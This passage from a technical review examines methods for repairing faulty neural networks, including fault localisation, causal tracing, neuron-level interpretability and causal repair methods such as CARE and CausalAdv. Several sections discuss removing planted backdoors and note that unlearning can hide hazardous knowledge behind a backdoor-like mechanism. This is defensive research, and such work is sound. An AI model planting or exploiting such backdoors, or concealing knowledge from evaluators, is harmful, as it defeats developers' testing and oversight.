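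The gains depend on the type of shift. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) sorts shifts by spatial frequency. Changes in brightness or contrast are low-frequency because they vary slowly across an image, while pixel noise is high-frequency. Networks made by choosing connections in a random network were more robust to high-frequency noise. For low-frequency shifts, a pruned network's accuracy mostly followed its accuracy on ordinary images. None of the network properties tested, such as how sharply the output changes with the input, consistently explained which networks were robust.

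*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why pruning can help in reinforcement learning. Setting weights to zero lowers an upper limit on how much a network's output can change when its input changes, so the guaranteed robustness never falls. However, a network with every weight at zero would be perfectly robust but unable to do its task. In simulations of walking robots, robustness rose until pruning began to harm task performance, which happened with about 40% of the weights removed for one robot and 50% for another. Training after pruning can enlarge the remaining weights and undo the guarantee.

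*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that an image classifier with 80% of its weights removed resisted adversarial attacks better than an ordinary full-sized one, on both familiar and unfamiliar styles of picture. The pruned network was produced by a procedure designed to help it generalise across styles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having fewer weights.

These results do not contradict the evidence about backdoors, because none of the methods is designed to find a fault. They change how an engineer builds the whole network, and the lottery ticket methods restart training or replace it. They also select connections for their value on the training data. If umbrellas predict rain in that data, a connection that detects umbrellas is worth keeping by that measure, even if the finished network is robust to noise.

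## Finding the faulty weights and explaining the fix

Vares and Johnson also complain that conventional fixes lack interpretability. An interpretable fix would come with an explanation of which part changed, why that part produced the failure, and what will happen on inputs nobody has tried.

For the engine with the reversed sensor, the explanation could be that the weight on the voltage is positive because voltage rose with temperature in the training data, whereas in this engine it falls. If so, errors should occur across the whole fleet with the new sensor, including engines outside the repair set. A supply disturbance should cause no extra error, because the weights on x₂ and x₃ still cancel it. An engineer can check both predictions before changing anything, but could not make either from knowing only that w₂ is the faulty weight. Fault localisation only ranks suspect neurons or weights,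 so it supplies at most the first part of such an explanation.

### Activity counts, gradients and forward impact

One family of methods borrows from software debugging, where a statement is suspicious if it runs often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. In a network, these methods score neurons instead of statements. Under a common formula called Tarantula, a neuron that is active on 80% of the failing inputs and 20% of the passing ones scores 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The score measures only correlation. If a weather classifier fails on images of people using umbrellas as sunshades, a neuron that responds to blue sky will score high even if it plays no part in the error.

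Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that scoring neurons one at a time misses faults that spread from layer to layer, so they score whole paths. They altered inputs to activate the suspicious neurons and reached a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for an earlier method that scores single neurons. This suggests that the chosen neurons can produce errors, but they did not repair any networks.

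Arachne, the method that Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, propose, combines two scores for each weight:

- the gradient of the loss, which measures how quickly the error on the failing inputs changes as the weight changes
- the forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron it comes from

Arachne searches only the last layer for faulty weights. It considers both a weight's gradient and its forward impact, because a weight close to zero can have a large gradient but hardly any forward impact. For each failing input, it takes the 20 weights with the largest gradients, then keeps those that no other candidate beats on both measures. A search algorithm then tries new values for these weights, favouring values that correct the failures and leave the classifications of 200 correctly classified inputs unchanged.

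The engine example shows how much these scores depend on the repair set. In the fine-tuning example, the first faulty engine had a load of 1, a voltage of −0.8 and a disturbance of 0.5, and the prediction was 1.55 too low.

| Weight on | Gradient, first faulty engine | Forward impact, first faulty engine | Gradient, all engines with the new sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 3.10 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Voltage | 2.48 | 0.40 | 6 |
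| Disturbance | 1.55 | 0.25 | 0 |

The table omits signs. With one engine, the load ranks first on both scores, so Arachne's rule would select only the weight on the load, which is the true cause of the temperature. Changing that weight alone corrects this engine but leaves large errors on both fleets, as the fine-tuning example showed. Across the whole fleet, the voltage has by far the largest gradient, and its typical forward impact is twice that of either other input. The scores then correctly identify the sensor, but they don't show that its response has reversed.

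### Arachne's test of localisation

Sohn and colleagues compared ways of choosing weights on three deliberately undertrained image classifiers. In each of 30 runs, they tried to correct one misclassified training image without breaking any of 200 correctly classified ones. The combined score succeeded in 63% of runs on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. Using gradients alone succeeded in 27% and 20%, and random choice never succeeded. Average accuracy after the repair was higher with gradients alone, but by at most 0.15 percentage points.

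The comparison favours the combined score because that method could change more weights. The two simpler methods chose as many weights as there were failing images, which meant one weight per run. The combined score selected about five on average when the repair set had five images. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 40,960 weights, so changing one at random was very unlikely to correct anything. The test therefore does not separate the benefit of a better ranking from the benefit of changing more weights.

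Another experiment gives better evidence about generalisation. Each repair set contained five pictures of cats that the CIFAR-10 network had labelled as dogs. After the repair, this mistake was 27.5% less common in the training data and 21.3% less common in the test data, so the fix extended to new pictures. However, the network also mislabelled more dogs as cats. The same pattern would appear if the repair had only made the network more likely to answer "cat" when the two classes are close, without making it better at telling the animals apart.

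The choice of weights also varied with the sample. Arachne selected about five weights per run, and 86 different weights over 30 runs on this one type of mistake. Some weights recurred, since runs with no overlap would have selected about 163. An engineer who sampled five other pictures would probably have blamed a somewhat different set of weights for the same failure. In *FairFLRep*, Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) adapt the two scores to find weights behind unfair decisions, and they acknowledge that linking high-level features to specific weights is difficult.

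### Shapley values

Neurons can also act jointly, which makes it harder to measure how much each one contributes to a fault. Suppose two neurons each detect half of a backdoor trigger, and together they add 3 to the score for the attacker's label, but neither adds anything alone. Switching on just one of them would make it look harmless. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, instead averages a neuron's contribution over every order in which the neurons could be switched on. Each of the two neurons adds 0 when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5.

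The exact calculation is impractical in a large network because the number of orders grows too quickly. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* introduces SHARPEN, a repair method that approximates it with only one backward pass through the network. For a backdoor, SHARPEN calculates each neuron's contribution to the output on a triggered image in both the faulty network and a clean copy, and uses the absolute difference as the neuron's score. It then ranks the layers by their average score, picks the highest-scoring neurons in the top-ranked layers and searches for new parameters for them.

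To test the ranking, the researchers separately repaired the top-ranked, random and bottom-ranked neurons. The table shows the relative reduction in the fault from each repair.

| Fault | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in an image classifier | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial attack on an image classifier | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Racial unfairness in income predictions | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

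This is stronger evidence than Arachne's that the ranking finds neurons useful for a repair. In the fairness task, even a repair using randomly chosen neurons removed over a third of the fault, perhaps because that network is much smaller, so any selection covers a larger share of it.

The backdoor result depends on a clean copy of the network from before the attack. Engineers rarely have one, and if they did, they could use it instead of repairing the faulty network. In the adversarial task, the researchers made the repair and test images with the same attack, FGSM, so the result shows that the fix works on new images but doesn't show whether it works against other attacks.

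### Activity under attack

*DeepProv* tests whether a repair carries over to other attacks. It records which neurons are active, and how strongly, on ordinary and attacked inputs. A second network learns to tell the two kinds of record apart, and an attribution method identifies the neurons that matter most to its decision. Without changing the original network's weights, DeepProv then silences neurons that are active only under attack and moves the activity of other suspicious neurons towards its typical value on ordinary inputs.

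According to the paper, repairing just one layer improves accuracy under attack by about 55% on average. This must mean percentage points, since the listed gains are differences between accuracies. For example, the accuracy of a digit classifier attacked with FGSM rose from 5.9% to 73.1%, more than a twelvefold increase. The 14 gains listed for repairs across all layers average only about 43 points, so 55 looks too high as a typical figure.

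The next table shows the digit classifier's accuracy under five attacks. SPSA and Square do not use the network's gradients, and APGD-DLR is a stronger variant of PGD.

| Attack used for the repair | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | APGD-DLR | Square | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 40.6% | 38.4% | 97.7% |
| FGSM | 73.1% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 50.3% | 40.5% | 97.1% |
| SPSA | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.5% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 95.9% |
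| Square | 9.0% | 5.9% | 10.5% | 61.7% | 58.3% | 97.6% |

The attacks fall into two groups. A repair based on FGSM or SPSA works against FGSM, PGD and SPSA, while one based on Square works against Square and APGD-DLR. A repair helps little against attacks outside its group, and the SPSA repair makes the network 11 to 15 points less accurate against them. DeepProv's scores did not predict these groups, and the researchers found them only by testing every repair against every attack. An explanation of why the selected neurons cause errors might have predicted the groups.

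### Whether the location of a behaviour shows where to change it

A part can contribute to a behaviour without being the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal activity. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
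2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle". The probability drops to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the recorded activity at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability returns to 0.462, those layers have restored half of what the noise removed.

Causal tracing sets a network's internal values from outside, which makes it an intervention in the sense defined earlier. This experiment is therefore also relevant to causal methods of repair.

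Hase and colleagues then used the ROME editing method to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. They expected edits to work best where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

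This is partly because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added most when fine-tuning had to produce the correct fact from the same kind of noisy prompt that tracing uses.

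Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others, because each layer of a language model adds to a shared running total. On this view, a fact could have been stored in many different layers, and happens to be stored in some of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repairs of SqueezeNet fit this idea, since changing any one of seven layers was enough to repair the network.

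In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report research at Anthropic in which making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. They conclude that models recall facts through several paths. Tracing could therefore find one path while an edit changes the answer through another.

These results concern short factual prompts, and Hase and colleagues warn against applying them too widely. They tested whether edits also worked on paraphrased prompts and left facts about similar subjects unchanged, but not whether related facts changed as they should. Editing at the traced location might work better on that harder test.

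SHARPEN's repairs depended heavily on location, which seems to contradict their results. But location probably matters more when a repair method can change less. SHARPEN adjusts a small set of neurons, so a bad selection leaves it nothing useful to adjust, whereas ROME can rewrite how an entire layer responds to a subject.

### Neurons as the unit of repair

Repairing individual neurons makes most sense if each neuron has a recognisable role. According to the superposition account described earlier, one neuron can help represent several unrelated features. Changing it to fix one error could then cause errors on unrelated inputs, and knowing the neuron's role would not help the engineer find them. A better target would be a direction that combines many neurons, such as a feature found by a sparse autoencoder.

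Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged this view in October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks researchers misread it. Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs as two separate "poles", Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how much weak activity counts and on what qualifies as one job.

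An engineer can better predict what a repair might break if a neuron's functions are related. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An engineer who removed it would know to test questions about ships and steam power, but would have no reason to test tax law if the neuron also handled that.

Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion by examining both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both in answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in answers about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its effect is consistent, but suppressing the neuron to correct an answer about the software could also damage an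 answer about the Bible.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders can. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also describe neurons as sparse and predictable. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts of one model selected for each token, its prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

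inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many of them. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, an engineer may therefore have to examine far more of them to explain a single failure in a large model.

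Neither view implies that a fault will be in one place. If neurons mostly represent single concepts, engineers can better predict the side effects of changing one, but a complete repair may still involve many neurons. If neurons mix unrelated concepts, a ranking can still find the ones that make a repair work, as SHARPEN's did, but engineers learn little from it about what else those neurons do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a concern about the prompts researchers use to study neurons, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems nobody has seen yet. A description that fits a neuron's behaviour on familiar text may not cover the input on which the repair fails.

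### Explanation and generalisation

How easily a repair can be interpreted does not determine how well it generalises. With Fu and Li's local patches, the engineer knows exactly what changed, yet the patches corrected only the listed digits. Training on ethical advice improved Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in very different situations, although the researchers could not identify why.

Not knowing why a network fails can contribute indirectly to a failed repair. An engineer who does not know that a car classifier relies on backgrounds has no reason to collect pictures with balanced backgrounds, and may fine-tune on whatever failures are available. The repair then generalises poorly because the data were poor. Developers are also starting to prioritise finding the reasons for failures. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates partly on the root causes of unwanted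 behaviour, and that these investigations often depend on which features of the context drove a model's decision.

Poor interpretability hides failures to generalise. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined language models that had gone through "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on questions about the subject, as intended, but a comparison of individual neurons before and after the training suggested that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Where unlearning did generalise, it seemed to work through a mechanism like a backdoor. If that is right, inputs that avoid the mechanism should bring the knowledge back, and developers can test for this before release.

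Broader testing can reveal the same problems without any knowledge of the neurons. Tests on pictures with misleading objects exposed the classifiers that had replaced one shortcut with another, and a little extra training exposed the backdoors that remained after pruning. In both cases, though, someone first had to suspect what might be wrong, and an engineer with a good explanation knows which test to run.

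## Repair guided by causal analysis, and what its tests show

Causal repair methods aim to find out why a network fails before changing it. Some intervene on the network's neurons, while others start from a model of how its inputs and labels arise. Of these methods, Vares and Johnson most often cite CARE, by Sun and colleagues. Like the methods in the previous section, CARE ranks neurons, but it bases the ranking on interventions.

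### How CARE works

CARE needs a number y that measures the misbehaviour. For a backdoor, y is the network's score for the attacker's label. For unfairness, it is the difference between the outputs for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender. The repair then has five steps:

1. Check whether the network already has the desired property, and stop if it does.
2. Hold one hidden neuron at a fixed value β, run a sample of inputs through the network and average y. This gives E[y | do(neuron = β)]. Repeat for every hidden neuron.
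3. Rank the neurons by this average and keep the top 10%.
4. Search for new weights for those neurons.
5. Check the property and the accuracy again, and reject the repair if accuracy has fallen by more than three percentage points.

The average causal effect defined earlier compares a neuron when it is on with the same neuron when it is off. Most neurons take a continuous range of values, so Sun and colleagues use a single value, β, instead of comparing two. They do not say what β is, although the choice can change the ranking.

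In the traffic sign classifier used earlier to explain pruning, the sticky note neuron adds three times its output to the score for "speed limit". Suppose 30% of the clean photographs show speed-limit signs, so the average score for that label is 0.3. Holding the note neuron at 1 raises the average to 3.3. Holding the speed-limit neuron at 1 raises it to 1, and holding the stop-sign or warning-sign neuron at 1 leaves it at 0.3, so the note neuron ranks first. If each neuron is held at 0 instead (β = 0), the average is 0.3 for the note, stop-sign and warning-sign neurons, and the ranking no longer singles out the backdoor.

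The search in step 4 uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves 20 candidate sets of weights, called particles, through the space of possible weights. If w is a particle's current weights and v its velocity, each step computes

- v ← 0.8v + r₁(p − w) + r₂(g − w)
- w ← w + v

where p is the best set of weights that this particle has found, g is the best that any particle has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. According to the paper, every particle starts at the original weights with zero velocity. All the terms would then be zero and no particle would ever move, so the actual program must add some variation.

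The best weights are those with the lowest value of

- (1 − α) · misbehaviour + α · (1 − accuracy)

With α = 0.8, for example, losing one percentage point of accuracy is worthwhile only if misbehaviour falls by more than four points.

Sun and colleagues illustrate CARE with a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 1.30 percentage points. The target was a difference of at most 1 point, which Sun and colleagues say is so strict only for illustration. Using 12,400 samples, CARE ranked the neurons in two minutes and selected 13. After 17 steps of the search, the difference was 0.7 points, but accuracy had fallen from 0.88 to 0.86, which is about two more wrong predictions per hundred people.

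### Results on fairness, backdoors and collision avoidance

The table gives most of the main results. Failure is measured for fairness as the largest difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions, and for backdoors as the attack success rate.

| Network and fault | Failure, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 4.31% → 1.19% | 88% → 85% |
| Income, age | 3.31% → 2.30% | 88% → 86% |
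| Income, gender | 1.30% → 0.70% | 88% → 86% |
| Credit, age | 6.59% → 0.05% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit, gender | 5.24% → 3.74% | 100% → 100% |
| Bank marketing, age | 5.44% → 0.28% | 92% → 91% |
| Traffic signs, backdoor | 98.1% → 0% | 96.6% → 96.5% |
| Clothing, backdoor | 99.8% → 0.1% | 91.4% → 92.0% |

Unfairness fell by 61.9% on average. Sun and colleagues count all six fairness repairs as successes, but three missed the 1% target. The perfect accuracy on credit decisions is also suspicious, because real credit outcomes are hard to predict. The researchers probably measured it on data the network had memorised.

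The safety tests used three of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each broke a different safety rule. On 10,000 sampled violations per network, the repair reduced the violation rate from 100% to between 0% and 0.65%, and it caused no violations among 10,000 inputs that the network had previously handled correctly.

CARE outperformed three other repair methods in these tests. One was Sotoudeh and Thakur's provable repair, which removed 97.4% of safety violations on average, compared with 99.6% for CARE. None of the three was adversarial training, fine-tuning or pruning, so Sun and colleagues' results cannot show that causal repair generalises better than those methods. A later study by You and colleagues tested CARE alongside other repair methods under uniform conditions.

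### What the tests measured

The backdoor trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. Sun and colleagues assumed that the engineer would not know this, so they reconstructed a trigger from the network's behaviour. They added the reconstructed trigger to the test images and searched for weights that lowered its success rate. They then measured the reported success rate on the same images with the same reconstructed trigger.

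The search therefore optimised the same number that the researchers reported. A reconstructed trigger is not an exact copy of the original, so the white square may still have worked even when the rate was near zero. Sun and colleagues had planted the square themselves and could have tested it directly. They also did not retrain the repaired networks to see whether the backdoor would return, as it did after most of the repairs Min and colleagues tested.

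The researchers measured fairness on artificial people whose attributes they drew independently of each other. Working hours were therefore unrelated to gender, so a network that used them as a substitute for gender would get a perfect fairness score, much as it could satisfy PROF's specification. For this reason, the low scores do not show that the gap between real groups has closed.

The safety test is the best evidence that CARE's repairs extend to new inputs, since each rule covers infinitely many inputs and the repair removed nearly all the sampled violations. But CARE also used random samples of violations of the same rule to search for the repair, so this is generalisation in the narrowest of the four senses. Sun and colleagues did not test the repairs in a new domain, on another kind of failure or after further training.

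The search also gives no special reason to expect success there. It minimises both the measured failure and the loss of accuracy on the data it receives, as fine-tuning does when the engineer adds a penalty for forgetting. The causal analysis only determines which weights the search can change.

### Whether the causal ranking helps

Sun and colleagues tested the ranking by repeating the repairs with neurons chosen in other ways. The table gives averages calculated from their individual results. The first three columns of figures show how much of the failure each repair removed.

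| Choice of neurons | Fairness | Backdoors | Safety | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions (CARE) | 61.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 1.5 |
| Gradients | 73.6% | 27.4% | 35.7% | 17.8 |
| Random | 73.7% | 6.4% | 24.4% | 11.8 |
| All neurons, same search time | 67.8% | 36.2% | 74.2% | 20.1 |

The backdoor and safety results are good evidence that the ranking finds neurons that a search can adjust to remove the fault. For fairness, adjusting random neurons removed more of the failure than adjusting the ones CARE chose, but it also lowered accuracy much more. Unfairness is easy to reduce if accuracy doesn't matter, since a network that gives everyone the same answer treats all groups alike.

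The accuracy losses are hard to explain. In the income example, with α at 0.8, repairing the neurons chosen by gradient lowered accuracy by 14 points. By the search's formula, that result is worse than the original weights unless the share of pairs with unequal decisions fell by at least 57 points. But the rates for men and women had differed by only 1.3 points. Unless the original network treated more than half the pairs unequally, favoring men almost exactly as often as women, the search can't have worked as described on the data used for the table. The comparison of accuracy losses is therefore weak support for the causal ranking.

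### Gradients as small interventions

Sun and colleagues' objection to gradients, that they reflect only statistical correlations, is mistaken when the system under study is the network itself. The gradient of an output N with respect to a neuron with value v is the limit, as h approaches zero, of

- [N(do(neuron = v + h)) − N(do(neuron = v))] / h

It is the effect of a very small intervention, per unit of change. The network is a known function, so nobody has to estimate this effect from correlations in data, whereas activity counts such as Tarantula rely on correlation.

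The two measures differ in the size of the intervention. Suppose a neuron x is at 0 and feeds a second neuron that outputs max(0, x − 2). The gradient is zero because a tiny increase in x has no effect, but setting x to 3 raises the second neuron's output to 1. A large intervention can reveal an effect that the gradient misses, but it can also mislead if real inputs never push x as high as 3. The two measures agree where the rest of the network is linear. In the traffic sign classifier, the gradient of the "speed limit" score is 3 for the note neuron, 1 for the speed-limit neuron and 0 for the others, which is the same order as with β = 1.

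The fairness experiments do not isolate this difference, because their gradients measured effects on the favourable output, while the interventions measured effects on the gap between paired people. Gradients of the gap might have selected better neurons.

### CARE's ranking applied to the engine

Sun and colleagues say that CARE works with any measure of misbehaviour, so we can try its ranking on the engine with the reversed sensor. Let the three inputs stand in for neurons, and let y be the squared error on engines with the new sensor, which averages 3.5. Holding an input at its average value of 0 inside the predictor, while the engine runs as usual, gives these errors:

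- load: 4.75
- disturbance: 3.75
- voltage: 1.5

CARE keeps the neurons with the highest averages, so it would select the load and rank the voltage last. The order is the same for every β because β adds 0.25β² to all three errors. Holding the load constant raises the error because the load was improving the prediction, while holding the voltage constant removes error that the voltage was causing.

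Ranking the inputs by the size of the change from 3.5 would put the voltage first with β = 0 and the load first again with β = 2. An intervention measures a well-defined effect in the network, but the engineer still has to choose a suitable effect to measure.

Suppose the engineer does pick the voltage and searches for a new weight on it alone. The weight that minimises the error on engines with the new sensor is −0.25. It lowers the error on those engines to 1.25 but raises the error on engines with the old sensor from 0.5 to 2.75. The repair has changed the right weight but still reversed the dependence on the sensor, as ordinary retraining did. If the search counts both fleets equally, the weight becomes 0.125, with errors of 1.06 on the old sensor and 1.81 on the new one. As before, whether the dependence shrinks or only changes sign depends on the data used in the search.

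### CausalAdv

Zhang and colleagues begin with a causal model of images instead of neurons. In their model, the content of an image causes the label, while content and style together produce the image. An attacker then adds a perturbation calculated from the image, the label and the network's weights. Setting the perturbation to zero is an intervention that gives the distribution of ordinary images.

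Content and style are independent in this model, but they become correlated once the picture is known. A yellowish photograph might show a lemon in white light or a lime in yellow light. If the light is known to be white, the fruit must be a lemon. A network can therefore use signs of style to predict the label, and Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks succeed by changing the relation between style and label.

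This is a different kind of correlation from the one in the umbrella example. Umbrellas are correlated with rain across the training data, and cows with grass, even without conditioning on a particular picture. The model's assumption that content and style are independent rules out such correlations, although these are the most likely to break in a new domain.

The defence built on this model, CausalAdv, minimises

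- L(attacked) + γ · L(clean) + λ · [S(attacked) + β · S(clean)]

Here L is the network's error, and S is the error of a second classifier that predicts the label from estimated style features. The weight β is unrelated to the β in CARE. If γ and λ are both zero, only the first term remains, which is standard adversarial training. CausalAdv therefore extends one of the methods that Vares and Johnson criticise.

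The training pictures have no style labels, so Zhang and colleagues estimate style using the part of the network's internal representation that is uncorrelated with its class scores. This treats whatever the classifier does not use as style, so if the classifier relies on backgrounds, the background counts as content.

The extra terms also train the network's shared features so that style predicts the label both with and without an attack, rather than penalising the use of style. Debbi (2024), whose similarly named method *CausAdv* detects attacks, objects that Zhang and colleagues analyse spurious correlations without eliminating them.

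The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first two columns of numbers show results for the network at its best point in training.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% | 46.38% |
| The same, with the style terms | 80.42% | 54.44% | 51.82% |
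| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 52.80% |
| TRADES, with the style terms | 81.22% | 54.55% | 53.64% |

The style terms raised the best robust accuracy by 2.5 points over standard adversarial training but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.1 points. TRADES, which uses no causal model, achieved about two thirds of that gain with a smaller drop in ordinary accuracy. Adding the style terms to TRADES gained another 0.9 points. The style terms helped most clearly at the end of training, when they prevented about half of the decline caused by robust overfitting.

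The improvement also held under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On a larger network, robust accuracy rose from 49.58% to 51.56%. All these attacks used the same ℓ∞ threat model as training. Zhang and colleagues did not swap backgrounds or test a new domain. Moayeri and colleagues later found that adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds.

### Counterfactual repair and causal alignment

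*Towards robust neural networks* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) proposes a repair based on counterfactuals. A counterfactual question concerns a single case, whereas CARE's score is an average over many inputs. An example is what the network would have answered on a particular failing image if one neuron had had a different value.

According to Vares and Johnson, the method traces faulty neurons in this way and then adjusts them with NSGA-III, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. The algorithm keeps a range of compromises between repairing the fault and preserving accuracy, so the engineer need not choose a setting like α in advance. Vares and Johnson report improvements in security and fairness but give no figures. They also say the method needs heavy computation, sometimes lowers accuracy and may not suit larger models.

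A more recent method, HICAT, also modifies adversarial training. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "causal" to describe the object in a picture, as opposed to its background, and do not write down a structural causal model. They build on a kind of training that perturbs images to make the network more confident of the right label. They found that these perturbations shift the network's attention from the object to the background. HICAT therefore estimates whether each picture's background is helpful or misleading and reduces the influence of misleading backgrounds on the training target.

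On CIFAR-10, HICAT reached 54.56% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.10% for its predecessor, which treats every background as harmful. Ordinary accuracy rose from 83.95% to 85.92%. Robust accuracy was only 52.99% with one fixed setting for all pictures, so adjusting the setting to each picture seems to help.

HICAT may not measure what its name suggests. It deletes the object and checks how a classifier's confidence in the right label changes, scoring the background as helpful or neutral whenever confidence falls. If confidence drops from 90% to 10%, the background evidently gave little support, yet it scores close to the maximum, nearly the same as after a drop from 90% to 80%. Luo and colleagues also judged success mainly by accuracy under attack, which does not show whether the trained networks rely less on misleading backgrounds.

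Their preliminary experiment is more relevant to causal repair. When they removed the backgrounds from ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell a lot for some classes but barely fell, or even rose, for others. Treating every background as spurious would therefore discard useful evidence, just as the causal predictor for the engine discards a sensor that usually works.

### Causes in the network and causes in the world

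Sun and colleagues introduce structural causal models with a medical example, in which age affects both whether patients take a drug and how quickly they recover. Their own model contains only the network's neurons, so it leaves out the scene in a photograph, its correct label and the relation between the two. They assume that the inputs do not cause one another but may share a hidden common cause.

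CARE can therefore show that a neuron responding to umbrellas raises the score for "rainy", but it can't show whether umbrellas cause rain. If they did, and the photographs had the same correlations, training could produce exactly the same network, and CARE would give each neuron the same score as it does now. But the umbrella neuron would then be a sound basis for prediction instead of a fault.

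A repaired network works in a new place if it relies on relations in the world that still hold there, and no experiment on its neurons can reveal which relations those are. Vares and Johnson describe CARE as removing "biases in input data relationships", although its causal model does not represent those relationships. They conflate two senses of "causal" by promising fixes that rest on genuine dependencies in the data and then offering as an example a method that finds dependencies between neurons.

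Other researchers study causes in the world. *A Review of Causal Feature Learning in Deep Learning Image Classification Models* treats learning causal features from images as its own subject. It identifies the best features for classification as the label's Markov boundary, its smallest Markov blanket. As in the engine example, this blanket includes effects of the label, so a predictor that uses all of it can still fail when those effects change.

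Russo and Toni's method presents a person with a graph of the causal relations that a network has learned. The person corrects any relations that are wrong, and the new network is guaranteed to conform to the corrected graph. The repair is only as good as the person's judgement of which relations are wrong.

### What a defender could reply

A defender of causal repair could answer that the two kinds of analysis work best together, because interventions on the network show which feature drives a failure, and engineers can judge from their knowledge of the world whether that feature should matter. Ahmad et al. (2024) provide some support for the claim about interventions. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, they found that intervening on paths through the hidden layers gave more stable and faithful explanations than standard attribution methods, and they suggest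 using the results for model repair.

CARE could combine the two directly, because the engineer chooses the measure of misbehaviour. For the weather classifier, they could make pairs of photographs that differ only in whether someone is holding an umbrella, and set y to the difference between their "rainy" scores. Neurons that carry the umbrella's influence should then rank highly, and the search would reduce that influence. If the pairs included dusk, snow and indoor scenes, the fix would have a good chance of working beyond sunny streets. CARE's fairness measure already has this form, since it compares people who differ only in a protected attribute.

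This could plausibly produce a repair that generalises, but much of the benefit comes from the pairs, which an engineer could also use for fine-tuning. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CARE did no better on average than fine-tuning of this kind. Justifying the causal ranking would require showing that it improves on fine-tuning when both methods use the same pairs and are tested on the same new domain. None of the causal repair studies described here made that comparison.

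Supporters of causal methods acknowledge several limitations. Zhang and colleagues took their causal graph from human knowledge because learning one from high-dimensional data such as images is difficult. If the assumed graph is wrong, the repair may protect the wrong features. Vares and Johnson also warn that causal repair can reduce accuracy.

They also say that the complexity of causal models grows exponentially with the number of variables. This overstates the difficulty for CARE, whose ranking takes time proportional to the number of neurons. For a traffic sign network with 107,595 neurons, the ranking took 80 seconds and the whole repair about eight minutes on a small computer, though CARE examined only the final, fully connected layers. The ranking is fast partly because it tests neurons one at a time. Testing every combination would indeed take exponentially long, but testing neurons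 individually could miss the joint effects that Shapley values are meant to capture.

Vares and Johnson concede that causal repair has no standard benchmark. Sun and colleagues measured unfairness, backdoors and broken safety rules, while Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy under attack, so the two sets of results cannot be compared.

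## Sixteen repair methods tested under the same conditions

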